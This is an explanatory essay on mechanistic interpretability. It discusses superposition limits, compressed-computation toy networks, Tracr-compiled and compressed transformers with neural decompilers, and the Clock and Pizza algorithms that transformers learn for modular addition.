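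Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on computing that does not apply to storing. To store which of $d'$ features are active, when only a few are at a time, a network needs a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d'$. Suppose instead that it must be possible, by choosing the weights, to make the network output any $d'$ chosen ANDs in any order. There are $d'!$ orders, so the weights must hold about $d' \log_2 d'$ bits just to specify which one. A network with a fixed number of layers, $m$ neurons wide, has on the order of $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then

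$$m^2 \gtrsim d' \log d', \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \gtrsim \sqrt{d' \log d'}.$$

For a million ANDs, this comes to about 4,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit and computes every answer without error if at most two inputs are active.

The same counting applies to code. A program for a million arbitrary ANDs in arbitrary order needs as many bits as the weights do, so even a perfect decompilation would be extremely long. Hänni and colleagues' network can be narrower because its task, computing the AND of every pair in a fixed order, has a short description. A two-line loop can perform the same task. An investigator therefore can't tell from compression into few neurons whether a short program exists.

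Being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that someone who knows the weights of a suitable random, untrained layer can read every pairwise AND from it with a small error. A program that listed everything readable would consist largely of lines whose results are never used.

### The compressed-computation model

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to be a simple example of training finding such weights. They built it to test methods that split a network's weights, instead of its activations, into separate mechanisms. The network has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ embeds the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional space, which the neurons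 read from and write to, and the transpose of $W_E$ maps the result to the outputs. The target for each output is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection carries $x_i$ across, so the neurons should only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

With one neuron per function, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and must ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of $\tfrac16$ when its input is active, so the average over all features is $\tfrac1{12}$, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error than this on sparse inputs, and it treated all 100 features about equally. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

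Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The 100 embedding directions are random and not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection returns each input plus small amounts of all the others. The neurons can lower the error by correcting this leakage. In algebraic terms, the task is the same as training the 50 neurons alone on

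$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top} W_E,$$

where $M$ describes the leakage. If the network were really computing 100 ReLUs, it should still beat 0.0833 when $M$ is zero. It did not. Bhagat and colleagues then trained a network with the leakage present and continued training it without. Its error went straight back to 0.0833, which rules out the idea that the leakage only helps training find a good solution. When they replaced $M$ with random matrices of increasing size, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank.

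In the clean task, sharing neurons between features offers no advantage on very sparse inputs. Setting one input at a time to 1 produces 100 output vectors. These are all combinations of the same 50 vectors, one for each neuron, so they span at most 50 dimensions, while the correct outputs span 100. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the total squared error is therefore at least 50. A network that ignores 50 features already achieves this error, so sharing cannot improve on it. Unlike this network, the absolute-value networks have a ReLU at the output, which removes some of the interference and lets them avoid this limit.

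With leakage, the correct outputs are no longer equally strong in every direction, so a network can cover the 50 strongest directions, drop the 50 weakest and lose less than half. The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write almost entirely within the subspace of the 50 leading directions, with a sharp drop after about the fiftieth.

They did not explain the network completely, since weights they built by hand from $M$ alone also beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network. Strictly, 0.0833 is the right comparison only for the clean task, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs. The test without leakage is still strong evidence, because the advantage disappeared along with $M$.

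Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a way to make the same kind of network share its neurons. They removed the residual connection, so that the target is exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Each input is active with probability 0.02, so about two are active at a time. Trained with the usual squared error, the network still computed 50 outputs well and ignored the other 50. When they instead minimized the average fourth power of the error (the $L^4$ loss), it learned all 100 functions about equally well.

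The limit derived above shows why the exponent matters. With a single input at 1, the squared error summed over the outputs is at least 0.5 on average. The naive network concentrates its error, with half of the inputs producing an error of 1 on one output, so its summed fourth-power error also averages 0.5. If a network spread the same squared error evenly over 100 outputs, each would be off by about 0.07, and the fourth powers would add up to only 0.0025. The real network, which must also handle several active inputs, did less well than this ideal case, but its loss was still 28 times smaller than the naive network's. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similarly even spread of errors, with little variation between training runs.

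The stronger evidence comes from the weights. Each input's weights to the neurons fall into two groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, called its *codeword*, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates the neurons in its codeword and pushes the others slightly below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, which produces a peak at the correct output. The peak is too low, with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, because shrinking every output also reduces the errors in the many outputs that should be zero.

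They tested this account by placing the activation values produced by one feature on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was the largest. They also replaced all the weights with simplified ones built from only the codewords and three numbers. The resulting loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The difference comes from variations in the individual weights that they only partly understand.

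The two papers are compatible, since they study different targets and losses. Together they make a good case that the original network does not compute in superposition and that the modified one does. Language models are trained with neither of these losses, and whether their training favours such shared computation remains open.

### One line of code per function

The obvious candidate program in all of these experiments is `y[i] = max(0, x[i])`, repeated for each of the 100 functions. How well it describes the network depends on which solution training produced.

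The translation is easy when the network computes 50 functions and outputs zero for the rest. Fifty lines of the program have this form, each corresponding to one neuron, and the other fifty read `y[i] = 0`.

In the original model with leakage, the 100 lines would be misleading. The advantage that seemed to prove the existence of 100 functions comes from $M$, a by-product of the random embedding. A faithful program would have to include the effect of $M$, whose entries have no meaning for the task. Someone who switched on one input at a time could miss this, because they would see 100 similar responses, each at about 70 percent of the correct strength, and might well write 100 lines.

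For the network trained with the $L^4$ loss, `y[i] = 0.81*max(0, x[i])` is a good summary of the response to a single active input. It gives the wrong steps, however, and it omits the interference when several inputs are active. A program closer to the network's own steps would be:

```python
encoder = a*code + b*(1 - code)
hidden = relu(encoder @ x)
y = c * pinv(encoder) @ hidden
```

Here `code` is a table of zeros and ones with 50 rows and 100 columns, `@` multiplies matrices, and `pinv` computes the approximate inverse. This three-number version of the network is short, but every line handles all 100 functions at once. A reader can learn little from the table, because artificial codewords with small overlaps worked as well as the trained ones. The program is also difficult to edit, because switching off the neurons in one feature's codeword would weaken dozens of other features that use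 the same neurons, whereas deleting one of the 100 separate lines would remove only one function.

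## Programs compiled into transformers and then compressed

The toy networks each carry out a single step, and nobody knew beforehand which program, if any, would describe them after training. With a compiler, researchers can instead write a program with several steps, turn it into a transformer, compress the transformer into fewer dimensions and check whether the program still describes it. Lindner and colleagues ran this experiment with their compiler, Tracr.

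### From source code to weights

Their running example is a three-line program, `frac_prevs`, that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1] and the result is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and finds the values each variable can take. This list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. Tracr then translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categorical. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head that scores 1 for every pair of values that satisfies the rule and 0 for all others. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the head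 turns them into weights, so the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the others get practically none. A dummy token at the start of the input scores one half, so it receives attention only when no other position matches.

Next, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. The `frac_prevs` model has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP, and the first and last do nothing. Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others. The variable keeps that subspace through the whole network, even if only one layer uses it. In the `frac_prevs` model, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs (the tokens, the positions and a constant), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

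Tracr does not accept all of RASP. For example, it rejects most selectors that combine two rules with "or", because a single head generally can't implement them when the rules read different variables, as Lindner and colleagues proved. They could still compile a program for every task in the original RASP paper after rewriting a few of the programs.

### Recovering the source from clean weights

A compiled network is about as easy to decompile as a transformer can be, because every dimension has one known meaning. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, notes that a fixed procedure could undo the compilation but would be of little use on networks that Tracr had not produced. He instead trained a network to read weights and output code, hoping that a learned decompiler would also work on more natural weights.

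Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, got the better results on compiled weights. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one into a transformer. Their decompiler, which resembles a speech-to-text model, takes a sequence of weight matrices and writes a RASP program. On 1,000 new programs, 91 percent of its outputs compiled, 73 percent computed the same function as the original program, and 26 percent were identical to it. The abstract's figure of more than 30 percent for exact reproductions comes from a test in which the decompiler was given the true program up to the token it had to predict, which would not be possible for an unknown network.

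The 26 percent figure understates the decompiler's ability. In one output counted as an error, the decompiler wrote `abs(x)` where the source had `x if x > 0 else 0`. The variable was a count and never negative, so the two expressions always agreed. Tracr builds its lookup tables only from values it treats as possible for a variable, so both versions probably compile to the same weights, in which case no decompiler could determine which one the programmer wrote.

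The 73 percent figure may overstate the decompiler's ability. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs as some other program in the dataset, so the decompiler had already seen many of the functions. Baker found that his own random programs often returned the same value whatever the input.

Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their decompiler is far from practical use. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and a person may need several minutes to understand even these short programs. The most serious limitation is that compiled weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, whereas trained weights are dense and irregular. They suggest moving on to compressed Tracr models, whose weights come partly from training.

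### One matrix for every layer

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model with a single matrix $W$ that has $d$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the original number of dimensions and $d$ is smaller. Whenever a layer writes a vector $x$ to the residual stream, the model stores $Wx$, and whenever a layer reads from the stream, the model applies $W^{\top}$. A layer that should have received $x$ therefore receives

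$$\hat{x} = W^{\top}W x.$$

This is the toy network from the previous section without its ReLU and its constant. Each diagonal entry of $W^{\top}W$ gives how strongly one original dimension is preserved, and each off-diagonal entry gives the interference between two of them.

All layers share the same $W$, and every other weight stays frozen at its compiled value. Training adjusts $W$ to minimize

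$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert o_i - \hat{o}_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures the error in the final answer, and $o_i$ and $\hat{o}_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and the compressed model. The layers themselves still work in $D$ dimensions, so the two outputs have the same length and one can compare them number by number. The second term is there to keep the compressed model on the steps of the original program.

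$W$ can be absorbed into the compiled model's weights. If a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $A$, then $A(W^{\top}h) = (AW^{\top})h$, so one can store the product $AW^{\top}$ and not keep $W$ separately. Baker did this for all the layers and checked that the outputs stayed the same. The result is an ordinary transformer with a narrower stream and dense weights, whose dimensions no longer have labels.

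The `frac_prevs` model can shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss in performance, but performance deteriorates below 6. Lindner and colleagues examined an 8-dimensional version. The input letter x and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` had mostly kept their own dimensions, while the dimensions for the letters a, b and c had disappeared. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, did not select dimensions by whether the model used them.

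Losing a, b and c doesn't make the source code a worse description of the network, because the program only checks whether a token is x. The compressed network kept the dimensions for the positions, but they overlapped. Lindner and colleagues consider this consistent with the toy networks, since only one position is active at a time. The directions for `is_x` and the letter x also overlapped, which the toy networks could not have shown because their features were independent. These two variables carry nearly the same information, so someone examining the compressed network without the source code might well count them as one.

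### A sorting program that changed its encoding

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list without repeats:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

(The published version takes four lines and uses `<=` instead of `<`, but `<` matches the accompanying explanation.) `selector_width` counts how many positions each row selects. For the input [30, 10, 20], two tokens are smaller than 30, none is smaller than 10 and one is smaller than 20, so `target_pos` is [2, 0, 1]. The second line moves each token to its target position.

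In the compiled model, the count takes two layers. A head attends equally to the two tokens smaller than 30 and the dummy token. The dummy token contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, so the average is 1/3. In general, the head computes $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the count, and the next MLP recovers $w$ and writes it in one-hot form. A second head then compares this one-hot vector with the one-hot vector for each position. Their dot product is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so the head can test for equality with a single multiplication.

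After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs did not match the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two models' outputs, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same directions, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable `target_pos`. The compiled model gives each target position its own dimension, but the compressed model seemed to use only one dimension for all of them. The researchers concluded that it had probably switched from a categorical to a numerical encoding and stored the target position as a magnitude.

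The switch happened even though the layer weights were frozen and the loss penalized any deviation from the original layer outputs. $W$ alone can cause the switch by mapping the one-hot vectors for positions 0, 1 and 2 to multiples of a single direction.

An invented example shows why the source code is then no longer a true description. Suppose a head has to choose a token for position $i$, and each token's target position is stored as a number $t$. Multiplying $t$ by $i$ no longer tests for equality, since for position 1 the products are 0, 1 and 2, and the head would pick the token that belongs in position 2. A score that works is

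$$-(t-i)^2 = 2ti - t^2 - i^2.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the choice. For position 1, the rest gives 0, 1 and 0 for the three tokens, so the head picks the right token. This head selects the *nearest* target position, whereas the source code requires an exact match.

On any list without repeats, every target position occurs exactly once, so the two rules give the same result. They give different results on [10, 10, 10, 20]. No token is smaller than 10 and three are smaller than 20, so `target_pos` is [0, 0, 0, 3].

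| Position | Exact match | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | nothing | 10 |
| 2 | nothing | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |

Someone who trusted the source would predict that positions 1 and 2 find no match and fall back on the default. They would also misjudge the effect of interventions. A common way to remove a variable is to replace it with its average. In a list of three, the average of the one-hot vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives every position equal weight, but the average of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 is 1, the middle position.

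How the compressed model picks the right token is less clear. A head's score is linear in the quantities it reads from each token, so with a single number the score can only be highest at the largest or smallest target position. The formula above avoids this limit by using $t^2$. The real model presumably uses some other quantity in the stream, perhaps $1/(1+w)$, which the first head has already written there. Lindner and colleagues measured the mismatch between the layers, but they inferred the new encoding from average layer outputs and did not report an intervention to confirm it, so their explanation is only a good guess.

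The compressed model apparently still counts the smaller tokens and then moves each token according to the count, so the source code arguably survives at a coarser level. That may tell a reader roughly how the network sorts, but it is not enough for a faithful program. Tracr could not have compiled the numerical version, because its attention heads accept only categorical variables for matching.

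Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the source program was supposed to be the known correct answer for testing interpretability methods. The result doesn't rule out a short program for the compressed model. A new program with a numerical `target_pos` might describe the model well, but someone would have to extract it from the network, as Huang and colleagues do with ordinarily trained transformers.

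### Decompilers on compressed weights

Baker had to rebuild the compression method because the original code was not public, and his attempts suggest that the training only loosely constrains a network to follow its program. In one test on `sort_unique`, he set $d$ equal to $D$, so that there was nothing to compress, and started $W$ as the identity matrix plus a small amount of noise. Removing the noise would have given a perfect solution, but training removed only part of it. He attributes this to the sparse inputs, which leave most of the network inactive on any one example.

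He also tried training only on the layer outputs, without the term for the final answer. With random programs and half the dimensions, the compressed models gave the original's answers only 70 percent of the time on average, and some never did. Adding the term back raised the average to 98 percent. So a model could have a small average error in its layers and still give wrong answers. The reverse happened in `sort_unique`, where the answers were correct but the layers did not match the original's.

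Baker then trained decompilers on three kinds of network: compiled models, compressed models, and models with the same shape as the compressed ones whose weights were all trained from a random start to reproduce the compiled model's layer outputs and answers.

| Weights | Distinct networks | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
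| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Even on compiled weights, he recovered far fewer whole programs than Thurnherr and Riesen did later. His programs could be longer, up to 15 lines, and his decompiler predicted all the tokens at once, so it couldn't base one token on another. If it missed a line, every later line counted as wrong. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler wrote one token at a time, which they suspect helped keep its programs consistent.

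The scores get worse down the table, but the datasets also get smaller, and Baker was unsure whether compression itself caused the drop. The decompiler for compressed models memorized its training examples much more readily, and he could not afford to generate more. (The 150,000 compressed models had taken about 20,000 hours of processor time.)

The labels are also a problem, because each compressed network was labeled with the source code of the model it came from. If a network had changed its encoding the way `sort_unique` did, the decompiler was scored as correct for producing a program that the network no longer followed. Baker tried to prevent this by discarding networks whose layer outputs differed too much from the original model's, but any such cutoff lets some differences through. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead gets realistic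 weights with a known program by translating compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

### Fewer dimensions without more overlap

Compression was meant to produce superposition, so one would expect superposition to be the main problem with compressed models. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how much superposition such models had. They compiled two programs into transformers, one that reverses lists and one that sorts them, for lists of up to five items drawn from five symbols, and then compressed both models step by step.

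They needed a way to count features without relying on the source code. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and computed each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

$F$ is 4 if four latents have equal shares of the activation, and about 1.2 if one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of dimensions and count a ratio above 1 as superposition.

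The compiled model for reversal has 45 dimensions and a ratio of only about 0.3. Removing dimensions raised the ratio towards 1, with about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers. So most of the 45 dimensions were redundant, because Tracr reserves space for every variable in every layer.

Below that point, the ratio did not exceed 1. The number of features fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance declined and then collapsed. This happened even though Bereska and colleagues had added a ReLU after $W^{\top}W$, which had made superposition worthwhile in the toy networks. Lindner and colleagues' method has no such ReLU.

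Bereska and colleagues say the likely reason is that the features, unlike those in the toy networks, are not sparse. Every position in a list to be reversed holds a symbol and an index, and the network must always use both. They did not test this explanation by varying the sparsity.

The count also depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues generally recommend using it only to compare networks. They make an exception here because performance broke down where the count reached the number of dimensions. They measured only the final layer, so an earlier layer could have had a higher count. The results cover only two tasks, which they describe as exploratory. The overlapping positions in `frac_prevs` don't contradict these results, because that was a different program and directions can overlap without outnumbering the dimensions.

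If the measurement is right, compression can invalidate a program without any superposition. In the `sort_unique` model, the target position for a list of five takes five dimensions as a one-hot vector but only one as a number. If the compressed network treats the position as a single quantity, it has one feature in one dimension, and nothing interferes with it. This would still look like extreme superposition when compared with the compiled model, because five directions have collapsed onto one line. A sparse autoencoder could find that direction perfectly, and the program's step `select(target_pos, indices, ==)` would still be wrong.

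In `frac_prevs`, by contrast, the positions shared dimensions, but there is no sign that the network stopped implementing its three lines of code. Someone who knew the overlapping directions could read the variables and keep the program. Separating directions doesn't help with `sort_unique`, where the investigator has to find out what the variable now represents and rewrite the lines that use it.

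## Modular addition by trigonometry

Tracr's compressed sorting network seems to have replaced a one-hot variable with a single number. Transformers trained in the ordinary way on modular addition store their variables as angles instead, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail how the networks compute with these angles. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, $p = 12$, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In Python, the task is `(a+b)%p`.

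Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p = 113$. Its input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its MLP layer has 512 neurons. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered these correctly but did badly on the remaining pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

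### Adding angles

The network places each number on a circle. The number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores it as the two coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go around the circle. To add $a$ and $b$, the network adds their angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

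$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ has the same angle as the sum. Given the first two results, the last step is only a matrix multiplication, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants for each candidate. The network does this calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

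For example, $3 + 5 = 1$ modulo 7. At frequency 1, each step on the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes the point (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). The identities combine these into (0.623, 0.782), which is the point for 1. The candidates then get the following scores.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
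| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.623, a gap of 0.377. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a gap of 3.5. A network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Without any rescaling, these scores would give the right answer a probability of 31 percent with one frequency and 85 percent with three.

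The answer is 1 because its score, a real number, is larger than the other six. No step of this calculation subtracts 7 or checks whether the sum has reached 7. If noise lowered the score of 1 by 0.2 and raised the score of 2 by 0.2, the one-frequency version would output 2, while the three-frequency version would still output 1 with a smaller lead. Nothing in `(a+b)%7` corresponds to the size of the lead.

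For larger $p$, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong one. With $p = 113$, their scores differ by only 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses. At frequency 14, for instance, the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer a score of −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score 2.59.

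### What the weights and interventions show

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the network's weights. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that maps neuron activations to scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the activations were approximately $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the scores.

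The interventions are more convincing than the fits. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short polynomials in sines and cosines of one frequency, which raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. Four more training runs produced the same kind of network, each with its own three or four frequencies.

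The identities also require multiplication, which a single neuron cannot do, since it adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU. Part of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. Each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$, with weights $A$ and $1 - A$. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the vectors it copies, it writes

$$\tfrac12\big(v(a) + v(b)\big) + \big(A - \tfrac12\big)\big(v(a) - v(b)\big).$$

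In this network, $A - \tfrac12$ was close to a multiple of $\cos wa - \cos wb$, apart from a shift in the angle. If $v(a)$ also contains $\cos wa$, the last term contains $(\cos wa - \cos wb)^2$ and therefore the product $\cos wa \cos wb$.

Only two of the four heads multiplied in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two heads had opposite attention patterns, so their products cancelled and the heads only amplified the sines and cosines. The MLP layer presumably produced the products for the remaining three frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how its neurons could do this.

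### Three candidate programs

The account so far can be written as a program:

```python
def add(a, b):
    score = [0] * 113
    for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):
        w = 2 * pi * k / 113
        x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)
        for c in range(113):
            score[c] += x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c)
    return score.index(max(score))
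```

It competes with `(a+b)%113` at one extreme and with the network's own weights, about 226,000 numbers, at the other.

| Program | Outputs | Steps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(a+b)%113` | same answers on nearly all pairs | different | the frequencies and all the scores |
| Cosine formula | same answers on nearly all pairs, and similar scores | same main quantities | how the neurons multiply, and small deviations in the scores |
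| Weights | identical | identical | nothing, but a person can't read them |

The one-line program gives the right answer, but we can't use it to predict the effects of interventions such as removing frequency 14, because it has no variable that corresponds to that frequency. The cosine formula predicts that removing the frequency will shrink the correct answer's lead, and it also predicts which wrong answers will come closest. Only the formula's list of frequencies differs between training runs.

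The formula is an idealization of the network, however. When Nanda and colleagues computed the loss from the fitted cosines instead of the network's own scores, it fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. The network therefore does something that the formula omits, and this makes its scores a little worse but hardly affects its answers.

### Midpoints instead of sums of angles

A network whose attention can't depend on the input can't multiply in its attention heads. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained such networks with $p = 59$ and found that they still solved the task. They named the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and the new method the Pizza.

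With constant attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

It lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. The MLP layer then has to double this angle. Absolute values can do it, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons give an absolute value. The resulting score is

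$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is new, and it makes the lead depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The Clock gives each a lead of 0.377. The Pizza gives 4 + 4 the same lead, but 3 + 5 only 0.235 and 2 + 6 only 0.084. If two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, and the network can't compute the sum from it. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have this midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10.

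Zhong and colleagues tested the Pizza formula by keeping one circle of the embeddings at a time. In a network with constant attention, the formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. With one circle, this network got 33 percent of the sums right and failed on the pairs the formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91 percent right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. A network with ordinary attention got 100 percent right with three circles.

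These formulas don't describe every network that learns the task. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the main components of its embeddings were almost pure waves. All of their transformers reached 100 percent accuracy, but 34 percent of those with one layer qualified as circular, and about 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work. The threshold was strict, so some of the excluded networks may still use waves, but less cleanly.

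### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do this, using a model with constant attention, $p = 59$ and 512 neurons.

They found that nearly every neuron works at a single frequency. Its input is a wave in $a$ and $b$, shifted by an angle $\phi$ (the phase) that differs between neurons. Its effect on the scores is a wave in $c$, shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. Apart from the factor that depends on $a - b$, the neurons of one frequency together compute

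$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi_i),$$

where $k$ now includes the constant $2\pi/p$, and $w_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos k(a+b-c).$$

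Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The rectangle's width comes from the neuron's weights, and its height comes from the neuron's activation.

The integral doubles the angle because the ReLU bends the wave. A cosine with its negative half cut off is a sum of several waves:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

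Multiplying by a wave that contains $2\phi$ and integrating over $\phi$ cancels every term except the one with $2\theta$. So the multiplication $\cos wa \cos wb$, which no single neuron can perform, is spread over all the neurons of that frequency.

In the network Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent. They also bounded this error from the weights, without running the network on all the pairs, but these bounds were much looser, at 48 to 70 percent. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. The measured error in those 100 networks was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

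They also explained why the Clock formula fitted the network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The network had constant attention, and the Pizza formula describes its steps better. The Clock's better fit comes from a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos k(a-b)\cos k(a+b-c)$, which helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other, where the Pizza is weakest.

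### Whether the Clock exists

This result suggests that networks with Clock-like scores might not contain a Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue this for transformers with ordinary attention. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to the ReLU. In a Clock these inputs should form a circle, because pairs with the same sum share a point, while in a Pizza they should fill a disc with midpoints. The team found discs in both kinds of transformer, including the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. The two architectures were almost indistinguishable across hundreds of networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

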